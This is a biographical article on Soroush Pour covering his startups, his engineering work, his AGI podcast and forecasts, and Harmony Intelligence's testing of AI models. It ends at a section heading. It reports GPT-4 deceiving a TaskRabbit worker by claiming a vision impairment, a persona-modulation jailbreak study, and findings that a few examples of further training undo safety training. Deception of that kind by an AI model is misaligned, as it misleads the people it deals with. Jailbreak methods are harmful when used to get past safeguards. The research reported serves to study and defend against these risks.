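# Soroush Pour: career, The AGI Show and Harmony Intelligence

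## Education and companies before AI safety, to 2022

Soroush Pour is a software engineer and company founder who went to school in Sydney and university in the United States, and who worked in financial technology and cultured meat before moving full-time into AI safety in 2023. Pour then hosted a podcast, The AGI Show, and co-founded Harmony Intelligence, a company that began by testing AI models for dangerous abilities and now sells AI-assisted security audits. Before entering the field, Pour spent more than eleven years founding companies and managing engineers, with no recorded AI research job. Harmony's claim to security expertise relies heavily on Pour's work in those years.

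Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can or will do, and those relevant to Pour's career mostly test for dangerous abilities. Red-teaming is trying to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or misbehave. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find weaknesses before criminals do.

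### Duke and the first two companies

The fullest record of Pour's jobs is Stackforce's *Soroush J. Pour*, a third-party copy of a profile Pour wrote in the first person. The copy appears to date from early 2026, judging by how long it says Pour has held the current jobs. Most of the dates and duties below come from it, so they are Pour's own account unless another source is cited.

Pour completed the Higher School Certificate, the New South Wales school-leaving qualification, at Normanhurst Boys' High School in Sydney, and then a bachelor's degree at Duke University in North Carolina. The Org's *Soroush J. Pour*, a company directory profile, lists the subject as mechanical engineering. According to a 2021 guest biography on the Future Food Show, a food industry podcast, Pour held a full scholarship as a Robertson Scholar. The only source for the claims that Pour graduated magna cum laude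 and minored in mathematics is me.sh's *Soroush Pour*, a machine-written and partly garbled page, so they are best treated as unconfirmed. Pour's profile also lists the University of Cambridge under education, but the entry refers to GapSummit, a biotechnology event where Pour was a "Leader of Tomorrow", not to a degree.

According to Harmony Intelligence's seed funding press release, Pour also met Alex Browne, later Harmony's co-founder and chief technology officer, at Duke, and the two went on to work together at Plaid. In *Ep 5* of The AGI Show, Pour (2023) wrote that they had worked together "at multiple companies". He wrote this two months before the profile's starting date for Harmony, so there must have been at least one other company besides Plaid.

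WealthLift, Pour's first company, was a student business that taught beginners about investing. Pour and a co-founder designed and built the site, which used techniques from games to keep people learning. They also ran A/B tests, showing visitors different versions of a page and keeping whichever worked better. Pour reports that the company raised US$100,000 in seed money from three angel investors and had over 70,000 users and up to 40,000 visitors a month. It employed a full-time marketing manager, a chief editor and several writers.

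Pour's profile gives two dates for the sale of WealthLift. The summary puts it in 2011, while the job entry runs from May 2011 to a sale in December 2013. The later date is much more likely, because a sale in 2011 would leave at most eight months for everything in the job entry, and Pour's next company starts in December 2013. The Future Food Show biography says that Pour sold the company while still an undergraduate, which could fit either date because the profile gives no years for the Duke degree. The job entry also places WealthLift in Berlin, which is hard to reconcile with Pour attending university in North Carolina, unless Pour spent part of the period abroad. Pour doesn't name the buyer or give the price.

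Fireplace Labs followed, in the Raleigh-Durham area around Duke, from December 2013 to March 2015. It was a contract software business with three founders, and Pour calls it profitable. The company built a referral program for a wedding startup that identified a user's engaged friends on Facebook and sent them invitations. It also built a bot for a New York hedge fund to do Bitcoin arbitrage, which means buying bitcoin on one exchange and selling it at the same time on another where the price is higher. Prices could differ noticeably between exchanges in those years. The bot collected each exchange's order book (the list of current offers to buy and sell), converted the books to a common format and traded on the differences.

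pkg.go.dev's *go-bitcoin-multisig* (2018) reproduces a manual that Pour wrote at about this time for his open-source program in Go, the language of the arbitrage bot. Normally a single private key, a secret number, is enough to spend the bitcoins at an address. A multisignature address requires M signatures from a set of N keys. For example, three partners can each hold one key to a two-of-three address, and any two of them can spend the money. Pour's program generates the keys and writes the M-of-N rule and the public keys into a short script. It then converts a hash of the script, a kind of fingerprint, into the address. Anyone can pay into the address without knowing the rule. To spend the money, the holders must provide the full script and M valid signatures, with the signatures in the same order as the keys were in when the program made the address.

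Computers on the Bitcoin network are slower to process transactions of unusual form. In the manual, Pour gives the condition for a standard transaction from an *m*-of-*n* address as 73*m* + 66*n* ≤ 496, where the multipliers are roughly the sizes in bytes of a signature and a public key. A two-of-three address comes to 344 and passes. Seven-of-seven, the largest that the program allows, comes to 973, and Pour's test of one took 45 minutes to process. Pour also warned readers not to use the program's keys in production without a further security audit. The listing is dated March 2018, but the text must be older, because it equates 60,000 satoshi (0.0006 bitcoin) with 22 US cents. That implies a price of about $370 a bitcoin, and by March 2018 the price was in the thousands. The text seems to date from between late 2014 and early 2016. The program is better evidence of Pour's skill than any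 line in a profile, since anyone who reads Go can check the code.

### Plaid, 2015 to 2018

Plaid, a San Francisco company founded in 2013, makes software that connects other companies' apps to banks. Plaid's *Software Engineer*, a job advertisement, describes the purpose as helping people connect their financial accounts to the apps they use, and lists the payment app Venmo among its customers. An app sends its request to Plaid's API, a fixed set of commands for requesting data from another program, and Plaid deals with the bank, so the app's developer does not have to write a separate connection to every bank.

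Pour joined Plaid as a backend engineer in April 2015. Pour and three other engineers rebuilt the core API from scratch as its second version. Pour also worked on the connections to banks and on end-to-end tests, which check that the whole system responds correctly to a request. Plaid had about 15 employees when Pour arrived and about 170 when Pour left in August 2018. According to Harmony's press release, Pour and Browne were both among the first 20 employees, which is consistent with Plaid's size when Pour joined.

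In March 2017 Pour became an engineering manager at Plaid and ran three teams over the next seventeen months. One looked after the bank connections, which Pour describes as "very brittle but critical". Another was the platform team, which kept the company's live systems running and built tools for the other engineers. Pour formed that team, and it grew to five or six people. The third was Plaid's first dedicated cybersecurity team. Pour also set up the engineers' on-call rotation for emergencies and conducted hundreds of job interviews.

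The security team matters most to Pour's later career because Harmony now presents it as a credential. According to the Harmony Intelligence release, Pour's team protected Plaid from constant attacks, including attempted network breaches and credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one website in bulk on another. Pour's own description is more modest and more informative. It mentions hiring two senior security engineers, managing a group of outside consultants and pushing forward several "key security initiatives". Plaid's *Engineering Manager*, a recent advertisement for a similar post, suggests what such initiatives may have involved. Plaid's security engineers now build shared systems for encryption, logins and permissions, and network security, so that the company's other engineers can release software safely without each having to solve those problems again.

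So the team was small, and it was one of three under the same manager. This was real experience of building a security function at a company with access to a great many bank accounts, though it involved management more than breaking into systems. Pour had less hands-on security experience before 2023. It includes three months in 2019 as a remote application security engineer at Trellis, designing and building a system for storing the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. Startup Daily's *US-Australian cybersecurity startup hacks $4.75 million Seed round* (2025) repeats that Pour and Browne were early Plaid employees, but it follows the startup's press release closely and adds little independent confirmation.

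### Food research and the return to Sydney

Most of Pour's earlier career was outside Australia, although Pour went to school in Sydney and Harmony calls itself Australian-American. WealthLift is listed in Berlin, Fireplace Labs was in North Carolina, and Plaid was in San Francisco. Pour's run of Australian jobs began in November 2019.

Before that, Pour spent a year doing independent research. In November 2018 Pour decided to work on the sustainability of food. The reasons given in Pour's profile were human health, food security, the environment and animal welfare. The research included work on three New Zealand farms, two growing organic produce and one grazing dairy heifers. Pour also spent a week in Moree, a grain district of New South Wales, asking large growers whether they would plant protein crops such as chickpeas and mung beans. Pour interviewed supermarket shoppers for an Australian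 maker of plant-based food, read widely, and published a running list of the industry's problems and possible solutions. By the end of the year Pour had narrowed the search to alternative proteins, meaning substitutes for conventional animal products.

Pour then founded Synbio Automation, a Sydney business that built software and hardware for biology laboratories. It lasted three months as a separate venture. One client, a soil microbe company, needed to collect field data offline and upload it later. For another, a cultured meat company, Pour automated the capture of microscope images and built a system for labelling and tracking samples. Pour does not name that client, but the work closely resembled Pour's work from February 2020 at Vow, a cultured meat company in Sydney.

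In December 2019 Pour became an investor in and adviser to Ripe Robotics, an Australian company that builds fruit-picking robots. Pour joined its board in July 2021, and the profile still lists Pour there. Nothing suggests that Pour designed the robot. In Hammerich's farm radio report, *Ripe Robotics*, the chief executive, Hunter Jay, describes the machine as a giant triangle with several arms set at rising heights along its sloping side. Each arm has its own camera and computer, which it uses to find a fruit and judge whether it is ripe. RoboAusNet's *Ripe Robotics Autonomous Apple Picker*, an entry the company submitted to a robotics directory, lists four full-time staff at the time, a prototype built for under A$1.3 million, and trials with three large customers around Shepparton in Victoria.

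### Vow, 2020 to early 2023

Producers grow cultured meat from animal cells, without raising and killing an animal. *How exactly clean meat is created & the advances needed* (Wiblin, Cargill and Harris, 2018) describes the steps, based on an interview with the food scientist Marie Gibbons, who later joined Vow. The producer chooses an animal and a type of cell, takes a small biopsy, and puts the cells in a solution that imitates conditions inside the body. The cells then divide repeatedly, and thirty doublings would turn one cell into about a billion.

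Pour told Justin G., in *New Developments*, an interview series run by the software company Retool, that Vow was looking for the cells that perform best as food, in flavour or in nutrition, and that it worked with animals from cows to alpacas and buffalo. Such a search is harder than growing one familiar kind of meat because it requires growing and comparing many samples. Somebody has to photograph the cells through a microscope, repeatedly move small volumes of liquid between containers, and keep track of which sample is which. If scientists do all this by hand, the search can go only as fast as they can work.

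Pour, as Vow's first engineer, built a team of eight to take over that work, with tools for each group of chores. An imaging system let scientists capture and analyse microscope pictures in bulk. Liquid-handling robots did the transfers, and the engineers wrote the robots' instructions and the apps scientists used to operate them. Underlying databases recorded samples and stock. Pour found laboratory science badly short of software, and remarked that nobody had written an equivalent for cell biology laboratories of Google's book for engineers who keep websites running.

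In the interview, Pour described the choice between building and buying software as a question of how deep to go. The team wrote its own software for tasks that were central to Vow, well understood and likely to grow, and bought finished products for accounting and electronic lab notebooks. Pour also argued that a team building for colleagues should hold itself to a higher standard than one with outside customers, because colleagues cannot switch to another supplier. At each regular meeting with Vow's chief scientific officer, Pour asked what was slowing the scientists down most. The stated aim was to make each employee 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more productive. These figures are best read as a goal, since Pour offered no measurements and the interview appeared on the blog of a company whose product Vow was using. The interview does confirm Pour's role as head of engineering and what the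 engineers made, in a source other than Pour's own profile.

In January 2022 Pour became head of technology, a different sort of job because the new team covered all of Vow's research and development and included scientists and manufacturing staff as well as engineers. At its largest the team had about 35 people, the figure Harmony's release repeats. Pour held the post for nine months, moved to special projects in October 2022 and left early in 2023. Vow's cultured quail reached Australian restaurants only after Pour left, and Green Queen's *Australia’s Vow Appoints New CEO Amid Expansion Beyond Cultivated Meat* reports two rounds of job cuts since then, the first because regulators in several markets were slow to approve the product. Pour's profile ends the Vow entry in February 2023 and starts a sabbatical on AI safety in January, so the two seem to have overlapped by a few weeks.

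## The 2023 move into AI safety and The AGI Show

In a profile on Stackforce, Pour predicts that highly capable AI, "eventually reaching full autonomy and generality", will be the defining trend of the twenty-first century. Pour therefore decided to leave earlier work, study the subject and move into AI safety full-time, to help make that future safe and good for humanity. Pour then spent a sabbatical from January to July 2023 meeting people, building hands-on projects, making The AGI Show and taking the ARENA course in London. The profile doesn't name the people or describe the projects.

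### The ARENA course

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the practical skills behind AI safety research. Its second run began on 22 May 2023 and lasted six weeks. Those dates fit the sabbatical, though Pour does not specify which run he attended. In its call for applicants, ARENA expected 15 to 25 participants, some still students. It wanted strong programmers who knew Python, had about a year of university-level applied mathematics and cared about AI safety. It did not ask for machine learning experience, so a software engineer with Pour's background was a natural candidate.

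The course started with five days on how neural networks work and how to train them. Over the next nine days, participants built their own version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and studied mechanistic interpretability, which means using a network's internal numbers to work out how it arrives at its answers. They then spent six days on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and four on training large models on many chips at once. They spent the last six days on a project of their own. Much of the early teaching was through pair programming, with two people working through exercises together.

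This is thirty working days, enough for an experienced programmer to start running experiments on models but much less than a research degree takes. ARENA said it aimed to prepare people for jobs as research engineers. In a later call for applicants to its seventh run, in early 2026, it reported that some former participants had started AI safety organisations instead, as Pour did. Pour also took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course from the non-profit BlueDot Impact, and called it "crucial to my understanding of the field".

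### The podcast and its audience

Pour started The AGI Show shortly before the sabbatical, releasing a nine-minute introduction on 13 November 2022 while still working on special projects at Vow. The feed for the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show with Soroush Pour* lists fifteen episodes, including the introduction, totalling about 18 hours. The latest came out on 19 June 2024, and Pour had added no more by spring 2026.

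Pour promoted the show on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products. In that post, *Artificial General Intelligence Podcast*, Pour wrote that human-level AI was closer than most people thought, "probably in our lifetimes", and that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had shown it was time to pay attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seventeen days after the introduction, so it can't have originally prompted the podcast, but it probably made an existing interest more urgent.

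Pour's second announcement, *The AGI Show podcast*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. Pour described the intended listener as someone with roughly the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree who was not an alignment expert. The show would explain its jargon and assume no familiarity with the LessWrong community's terms or customs. Most readers of the post were presumably outside that audience, and Pour suggested that the show might suit "a friend".

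In the same post, Pour said the first run of episodes would cover when AGI will arrive, and the next would cover its implications and how people should respond. The first run had six episodes, from November 2022 to July 2023. The guests were Logan Riggs Smith, an alignment researcher; Jack Kendall, chief technology officer of the chip company Rain AI; Ryan Kupyn, a forecaster at Amazon; and Alex Browne, who appeared twice. Hunter Jay of Ripe Robotics co-hosted the first interview and returned for the sixth episode to make forecasts with Pour.

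Four of those six episodes featured either Browne, Pour's former colleague and later his co-founder at Harmony, or Jay, whose company had Pour on its board. In his notes for listeners, Pour mentions having worked with Browne, but he introduces Jay in the notes to the sixth episode without mentioning the board seat. The six episodes are better described as a conversation among acquaintances and a few outside specialists than as a survey of expert opinion, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

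### Kupyn and Browne on when AGI will arrive

Kupyn's credentials were in forecasting. According to Pour's notes to *When will AGI arrive?*, he had come first among more than 500 entrants in the blog Astral Codex Ten's contest to predict the events of 2022. This is good evidence of skill at questions that resolve within a year, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting AGI, where the answer may be decades away and a forecaster gets no feedback in the meantime.

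The notes don't give Kupyn's date for AGI, but his comments on the reading list show some of his thinking. He recommended *Animal Spirits*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, for understanding how emotion can drive forecasts, and as a reminder to watch his own. He also recommended Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which shows how people use systems in ways that defeat designers' attempts to make them safer. Kupyn thought such accidents had some bearing on AGI. This point concerns risk more than timing, because a safety feature that works in a test may fail once people start working around it.

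Browne had first appeared in January 2023, when he had been a machine-learning engineer at Edge Analytics for about three years and had worked with OpenAI's GPT-3 there. Four months later he got back in touch because recent developments had led him to expect AGI sooner. The biggest was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. In the notes to *Accelerating AGI timelines since GPT-4*, Pour listed results from OpenAI's report on the model. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, where its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. It solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode programming puzzles, up from GPT-3.5's 12, but only 3 of 45 hard ones, up from none.

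The rest of the list covered abilities that exam scores do not measure. Microsoft researchers had found that GPT-4 could use tools such as a calculator with very little instruction. Another team had improved its accuracy by asking it to check its own answers. In Google's PaLM-E, knowledge learned from text helped the model control robots, for which far less training data exists. In one safety test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

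These results support a shorter forecast because they weaken specific reasons for a long one. If language models could not use tools, correct themselves or apply their knowledge to the physical world, AGI might need several more inventions. In early 2023 the evidence was still thin in places, as the hard programming problems show, and the notes described a method for giving models an external memory as sometimes "brittle". The notes don't include Browne's revised date.

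### Pour's own forecast

Pour and Jay recorded their forecasts on 18 June 2023, drawing on the earlier interviews and other research. They disagreed about when AGI was likely and, according to the notes to *Will we see AGI this decade?*, debated bottlenecks, hardware and whether AI would need long periods of trial-and-error learning. The notes do not give Jay's dates or show which of the two expected AGI sooner.

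The spreadsheet of Pour's dates, published with the episode (2023), defines AGI as an artificial system that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful tasks that a human can do. This is a demanding definition because it includes physical work. The spreadsheet defines superintelligence as a system that significantly exceeds humans at those tasks, and an intelligence explosion as at least a hundredfold growth in the world's total intelligence in under ten years. Spread steadily over a full decade, hundredfold growth is about 58% a year.

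| Pour's forecast, June 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2043 | 2068 | 2068 (apparently an error) |
| Superintelligence | 2053 | 2088 | 2180 |
| Intelligence explosion | 2063 | 2098 | Never |

The last AGI entry repeats both the date and the explanation from the 50% entry, which looks like a copying mistake. Pour's intended date is unknown, but it can't be later than 2180, since a superintelligent system would also count as AGI. The "never" in the bottom row is deliberate. Pour saw at least a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion is impossible, so no date could reach 90%.

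Pour based the AGI dates on two scenarios. In the fast one, developers train AI mostly on existing and computer-generated data, using existing hardware with gradual improvements. AI then matches people at cognitive work by 2033, though at a high cost per hour, and takes another ten years to match them at physical and other remaining tasks. The slower scenario starts with about 25 years of waiting for better hardware. Pour then added ten years for gathering data and for reinforcement learning in which each step depends on the one before, and ten more for physical and other remaining tasks. The total is 45 years, which gives 2068.

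The hardware estimate comes from "bioanchors", a model by Ajeya Cotra. It uses comparisons with biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then projects when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, puts the model's median date at 2052. Pour's slower scenario reaches suitable hardware close to that date, around 2048. Pour himself added the twenty years after that, which explain most of the difference from Cotra's result.

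Pour also listed a much more sceptical analysis, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). His own figure for that year was at least ten times as high. The paper splits the arrival of AGI into a series of necessary steps, estimates a probability for each, and multiplies them. Even if each of eleven steps had a 60% chance, the combined chance would be only about 0.4%. One reader objected that the first step, finding workable algorithms, seemed to include obstacles that later steps counted again. If so, the paper's estimate is too low.

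So Pour put the chance of AGI arriving in the 2020s, the subject of the episode's title, at well under 10%. His career change did not depend on believing that AGI was imminent. A 50% chance by 2068 fits "probably in our lifetimes" well enough for younger listeners, but "closer than most think" is harder to defend if "most" includes AI researchers.

In February 2024, Pour interviewed Katja Grace about researchers' views. Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI and regularly surveys people who publish in the field. Pour's notes to *AI researchers expect AGI sooner* (2024) describe a dramatic shortening of researchers' timelines. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than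 in the 2022 survey and 21 years earlier than Pour's date for AGI.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so this date should be close to 2047, the 50% date for machines being better at every task. The 69-year gap means the answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace and Pour discussed why the survey's method justified confidence in its results, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate. It is better established that forecast dates are getting earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, though it found none of the forecasts especially reliable.

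By late 2026, Pour's fast scenario had held up better than the slower one. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI does not yet match people at every kind of cognitive work, but this rate of progress fits parity by 2033 much better than a wait until about 2048 for adequate hardware. These results involve no physical work, so they don't test the further ten years that Pour allowed for it.

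### Later episodes on how to respond

Pour turned to the implications of AGI with the seventh episode, in August 2023. Richard Dazeley, a professor at Deakin University in Melbourne, discussed technical and government responses. Dazeley later corrected some dates he had given for early predictions about AI, and Pour added several examples to the episode notes, including two that proved far too early: in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

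Most of the following episodes were about joining the field or understanding its research. Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact and Ryan Kidd of MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, explained how to get started. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy went through the main lines of alignment research, and Rob Miles talked about teaching the subject on YouTube. Adam Gleave, head of the research non-profit FAR AI, suggested a consumer report on the safety of AI models. Pour had just entered a similar business with Harmony, which was founded in July 2023 and began by testing models.

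The final and longest episode, at two hours and 42 minutes, was with Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT and co-author with Pour of a 2023 paper on red-teaming. One subject was the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. The method can only reward what people notice and judge correctly. A related doubt had come up in Kidd's episode, that RLHF might work for a while but probably not forever as models grew.

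Pour's notes to *Interp, latent robustness, RLHF limitations* link to research showing that further training on as few as ten examples can undo a model's safety training. This suggests that safety training can leave harmful abilities in place and only make a model less likely to use them. The notes also cover two possible remedies. Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. Developers can use it against some failures without first finding the prompts that would cause them.

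Casper's other main subject was interpretability, where it is hard to tell whether a tool has correctly explained a model. Filan (2023) had asked Casper about this on another podcast, AXRP, and discussed a benchmark that Casper had helped develop. The benchmark tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojans" in neural networks, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Because the researchers know what is hidden in each network, they can mark a tool's answer right or wrong instead of judging whether its explanation sounds plausible.

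## Harmony Intelligence as a tester of AI models, 2023 to 2024

Harmony Intelligence began as a third-party evaluator, testing AI models built by other organisations. Pour's profile dates its start to July 2023, the last month of his sabbatical. Airtree, a venture capital firm that backed the company in 2024, gives 2024 on its portfolio page, *Harmony Intelligence*. The earlier date is more likely. A magazine article about a November 2023 paper already calls Pour the founder of Harmony, and Pour (2024) said in *Third-Party Evals*, a short talk for FAR.AI that October, that the company was one year old and had four research engineers. Airtree may have listed the year it invested, or Pour and Browne may have registered the company some months after starting work.

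In the talk Pour called Harmony a public benefit company, one whose mission ranks equally with returns to shareholders. American law calls this form a public benefit corporation, and unlike a charity, it can pay profits to its owners. Pour didn't say where Harmony had registered, but many American start-ups register in Delaware. There, the company's charter must name a public benefit, and the directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company affects. If they turn down a lucrative contract because it conflicts with the mission, they have a legal defense against a shareholder who complains. But the form protects the mission fairly weakly, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and it doesn't make a tester independent of the labs that pay it.

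Harmony Intelligence's mission was to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of a society. In an early hiring post, the company listed the dangerous abilities a new engineer would test AI models for, including cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulating people, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. By October 2024, most of the work concerned cyberattacks and models' ability to act on their own.

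### Two papers

In November 2023, Pour published *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* with Rusheb Shah, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Arush Tagade, Stephen Casper and Javier Rando. They found that one chatbot could help produce prompts that made other companies' chatbots break their safety rules. The prompts worked about 36% to 61% of the time, depending on the model.

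In Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, Pour argued that the team had published because society should know the risks of these models, and because it wanted to "demonstrate to the world the challenges we face". Shah was more cautious. He thought the attacks mainly showed that people could get models to say things their developers didn't want them to, though such attacks might become dangerous as models grew more powerful. He also thought it unrealistic to expect developers to eliminate the problem.

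The second paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), combined existing lists of AI risks into one public database. It addressed a more basic problem than the first paper did, since people who write about AI risk often use one word for several dangers, or several words for one. The researchers searched academic databases, using preset rules to decide which documents to include. They found more by asking those documents' authors for suggestions and by checking the works the documents cited and the works that cited them. They copied each risk into a spreadsheet, with a quotation and page number so that readers could check it.

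They sorted the risks in two ways. The first is by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the model's release. The second is by domain, of which there are seven:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on a chatbot
- social, economic and environmental harm
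- failures and limitations of AI systems themselves

These domains divide further into 24 subdomains. A criminal using a chatbot to write malware, for example, is an intentional risk caused by a human after the chatbot's release, in the domain of malicious use. A chatbot revealing a patient's records is an unintentional risk caused by the AI after release, in the domain of privacy and security.

The first version, in August 2024, listed 777 risks from 43 frameworks. By March 2025 the team had added another 22 documents, bringing the total to 1,612 risks. The journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), lists 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The total grew because the team read more documents, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. Many entries must overlap, since about 130 of the 1,612 concerned exposure to toxic content. Because the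 team sorted each risk as the original document presented it, the database records what people have worried about, with no estimate of how likely each risk is.

The repository is still useful to a company deciding what to test. The average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains and none covered them all, so a tester working from a single list would probably miss something. Harmony's part was modest. Its only representatives were James Dao and Pour, listed seventh and eighth among the ten authors, and the lead author, Peter Slattery, was at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the FAR.AI talk, Pour called the repository one of Harmony's two papers but described it as work done with the MIT group, which seems fair.

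### Pour's account of good evaluation

In the same talk, Pour said that an evaluation should measure something consequential to be worth running. He complained that when a model triggers many of the existing tests, people dismiss the result as unimportant and don't change their minds about the risk. Harmony therefore looked for results that would matter, such as evidence that a model was about to change cybersecurity on a large scale.

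An evaluation also has to measure what its designers claim it measures, which researchers call construct validity. Pour thought this sounded obvious but was "exceedingly rare" in practice. Answering exam questions about viruses shows that a model has some knowledge of virology, but not whether it would help somebody do harm, because laboratory work also takes equipment and practical skill. Pour's main example of how to test this was a human baseline, which compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it.

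Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 90% on a written test of computer security. To find out whether this matters, testers give 40 junior programmers a day each to break into a practice network. Twenty can use only a search engine, and four of them (20%) succeed. The other twenty can also use the model, and seven (35%) succeed. The model has added 15 percentage points, a much more useful figure than the 90%.

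Even so, chance could easily produce that gap in groups of this size. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 42. With the same success rates and 400 people in each group, it would run from a gain of about 9 points to a gain of 21, and the testers could be fairly confident that the model helps. But they would have to pay 800 programmers for a day, so a sound baseline is expensive, which is difficult for a company with four engineers.

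By this standard, the persona modulation paper was an early effort. It measured how often models gave forbidden answers, but not whether those answers would help anyone do harm. Shah's caveat makes essentially the same point.

Much of the rest, in Pour's account, is ordinary software engineering. Testers often need to run a model many times on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can wipe clean. If one run leaves a password in a file, the model may find it on the next run and look more capable than it is. Pour's years at Plaid and Vow were good preparation for this work, though probably less so for choosing which risks to measure. Pour urged people to build evaluations instead of writing about how important they are, and to accept a limited test when a client couldn't manage the "gold plated version".

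Pour said that Harmony had by then worked with two top AI labs, a major government and a research grant maker. It typically measured one catastrophic risk in one frontier model. Pour named none of these clients and gave no results. In a later recruitment notice, Harmony also claimed to have contributed to safety evaluations of leading labs' models, again without names or findings. Confidentiality is normal in security testing, so the missing details are no reason to disbelieve the claim. But without them, outsiders can't judge how good the tests were or whether any lab changed a model because of them. The two papers are the only technical work from Harmony's first year that outsiders can examine.

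### The Australian Senate hearing

Pour's most public appearance in this period was before an Australian Senate committee studying the adoption of AI. The witness list in the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) shows that he appeared for Harmony in Canberra on 16 August 2024, the same day as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Greg Sadler, head of the policy charity Good Ancestors and spokesperson for the campaign Australians for AI Safety, appeared in the same part of the hearing.

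Australians for AI Safety's campaign press release, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, quotes Pour as warning that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that the results could be catastrophic if the government failed to act. Its description of Harmony's work lists election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI. The quotations come from campaign publicity rather than Hansard, the parliament's official transcript, so Pour may have worded them for the press.

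Pour wanted Australia to create an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had already moved to set up such bodies. He argued partly on economic grounds, saying an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry". In his view, Australian researchers and businesses had the skills but too little government support. Harmony was part of that industry and stood to gain from the proposal. More than 40 Australian AI experts had also supported an institute in a joint submission, and Microsoft's witness, Lee Hickin, saw value in Australia joining the international network of institutes.

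Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to encourage businesses to adopt AI, which Sadler argued competed with safety. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* describes a separate institute that would evaluate advanced systems, promote research on their safety and work with its counterparts abroad.

The senators gave Sadler and Pour questions to answer in writing, and the two organisations replied jointly at the end of August. The titles in the Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* show what each senator asked about. Tony Sheldon, the chair, asked about workplace participation. David Pocock, an independent, asked about regulating deepfakes and about the funding and structure of a safety institute. David Shoebridge, of the Greens, asked how to engage the government on safety issues that cut across departments, and how Canada's proposed AI law and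 the European Union's AI Act would apply in Australia. Pocock was the most receptive, and said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their safety institutes.

The Australian Senate committee reported in November 2024. Its chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models, including large language models, listed as high-risk. This would have subjected their developers to stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability. The committee noted the calls for a safety institute, citing Sadler rather than Pour, but didn't recommend one. Pocock (2024) went further in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, asking the government to fund a national safety centre in the next budget.

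The government did almost the reverse of what the committee had asked. In its response on 1 April, the Australian Government (2026) chose to rely on existing laws, changed where necessary, instead of a separate AI law. But it confirmed A$29.8 million over four years for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which ministers had announced in November 2025. The institute tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, but is not itself a regulator.

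By July 2026 the Australian institute was operating. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said in a speech, *AI Safety Forum*, that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month and had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Its budget is small. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports $120 million a year for the British institute, about sixteen times the Australian yearly average, and $50 million over five years for the Canadian one.

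Australia now has roughly what Pour asked for, about two years later. There is little reason to credit Pour's testimony in particular, since many others made the same request and Australia had joined an international commitment to "create or expand" such institutes before the hearing.

### Should evaluations be mandatory?

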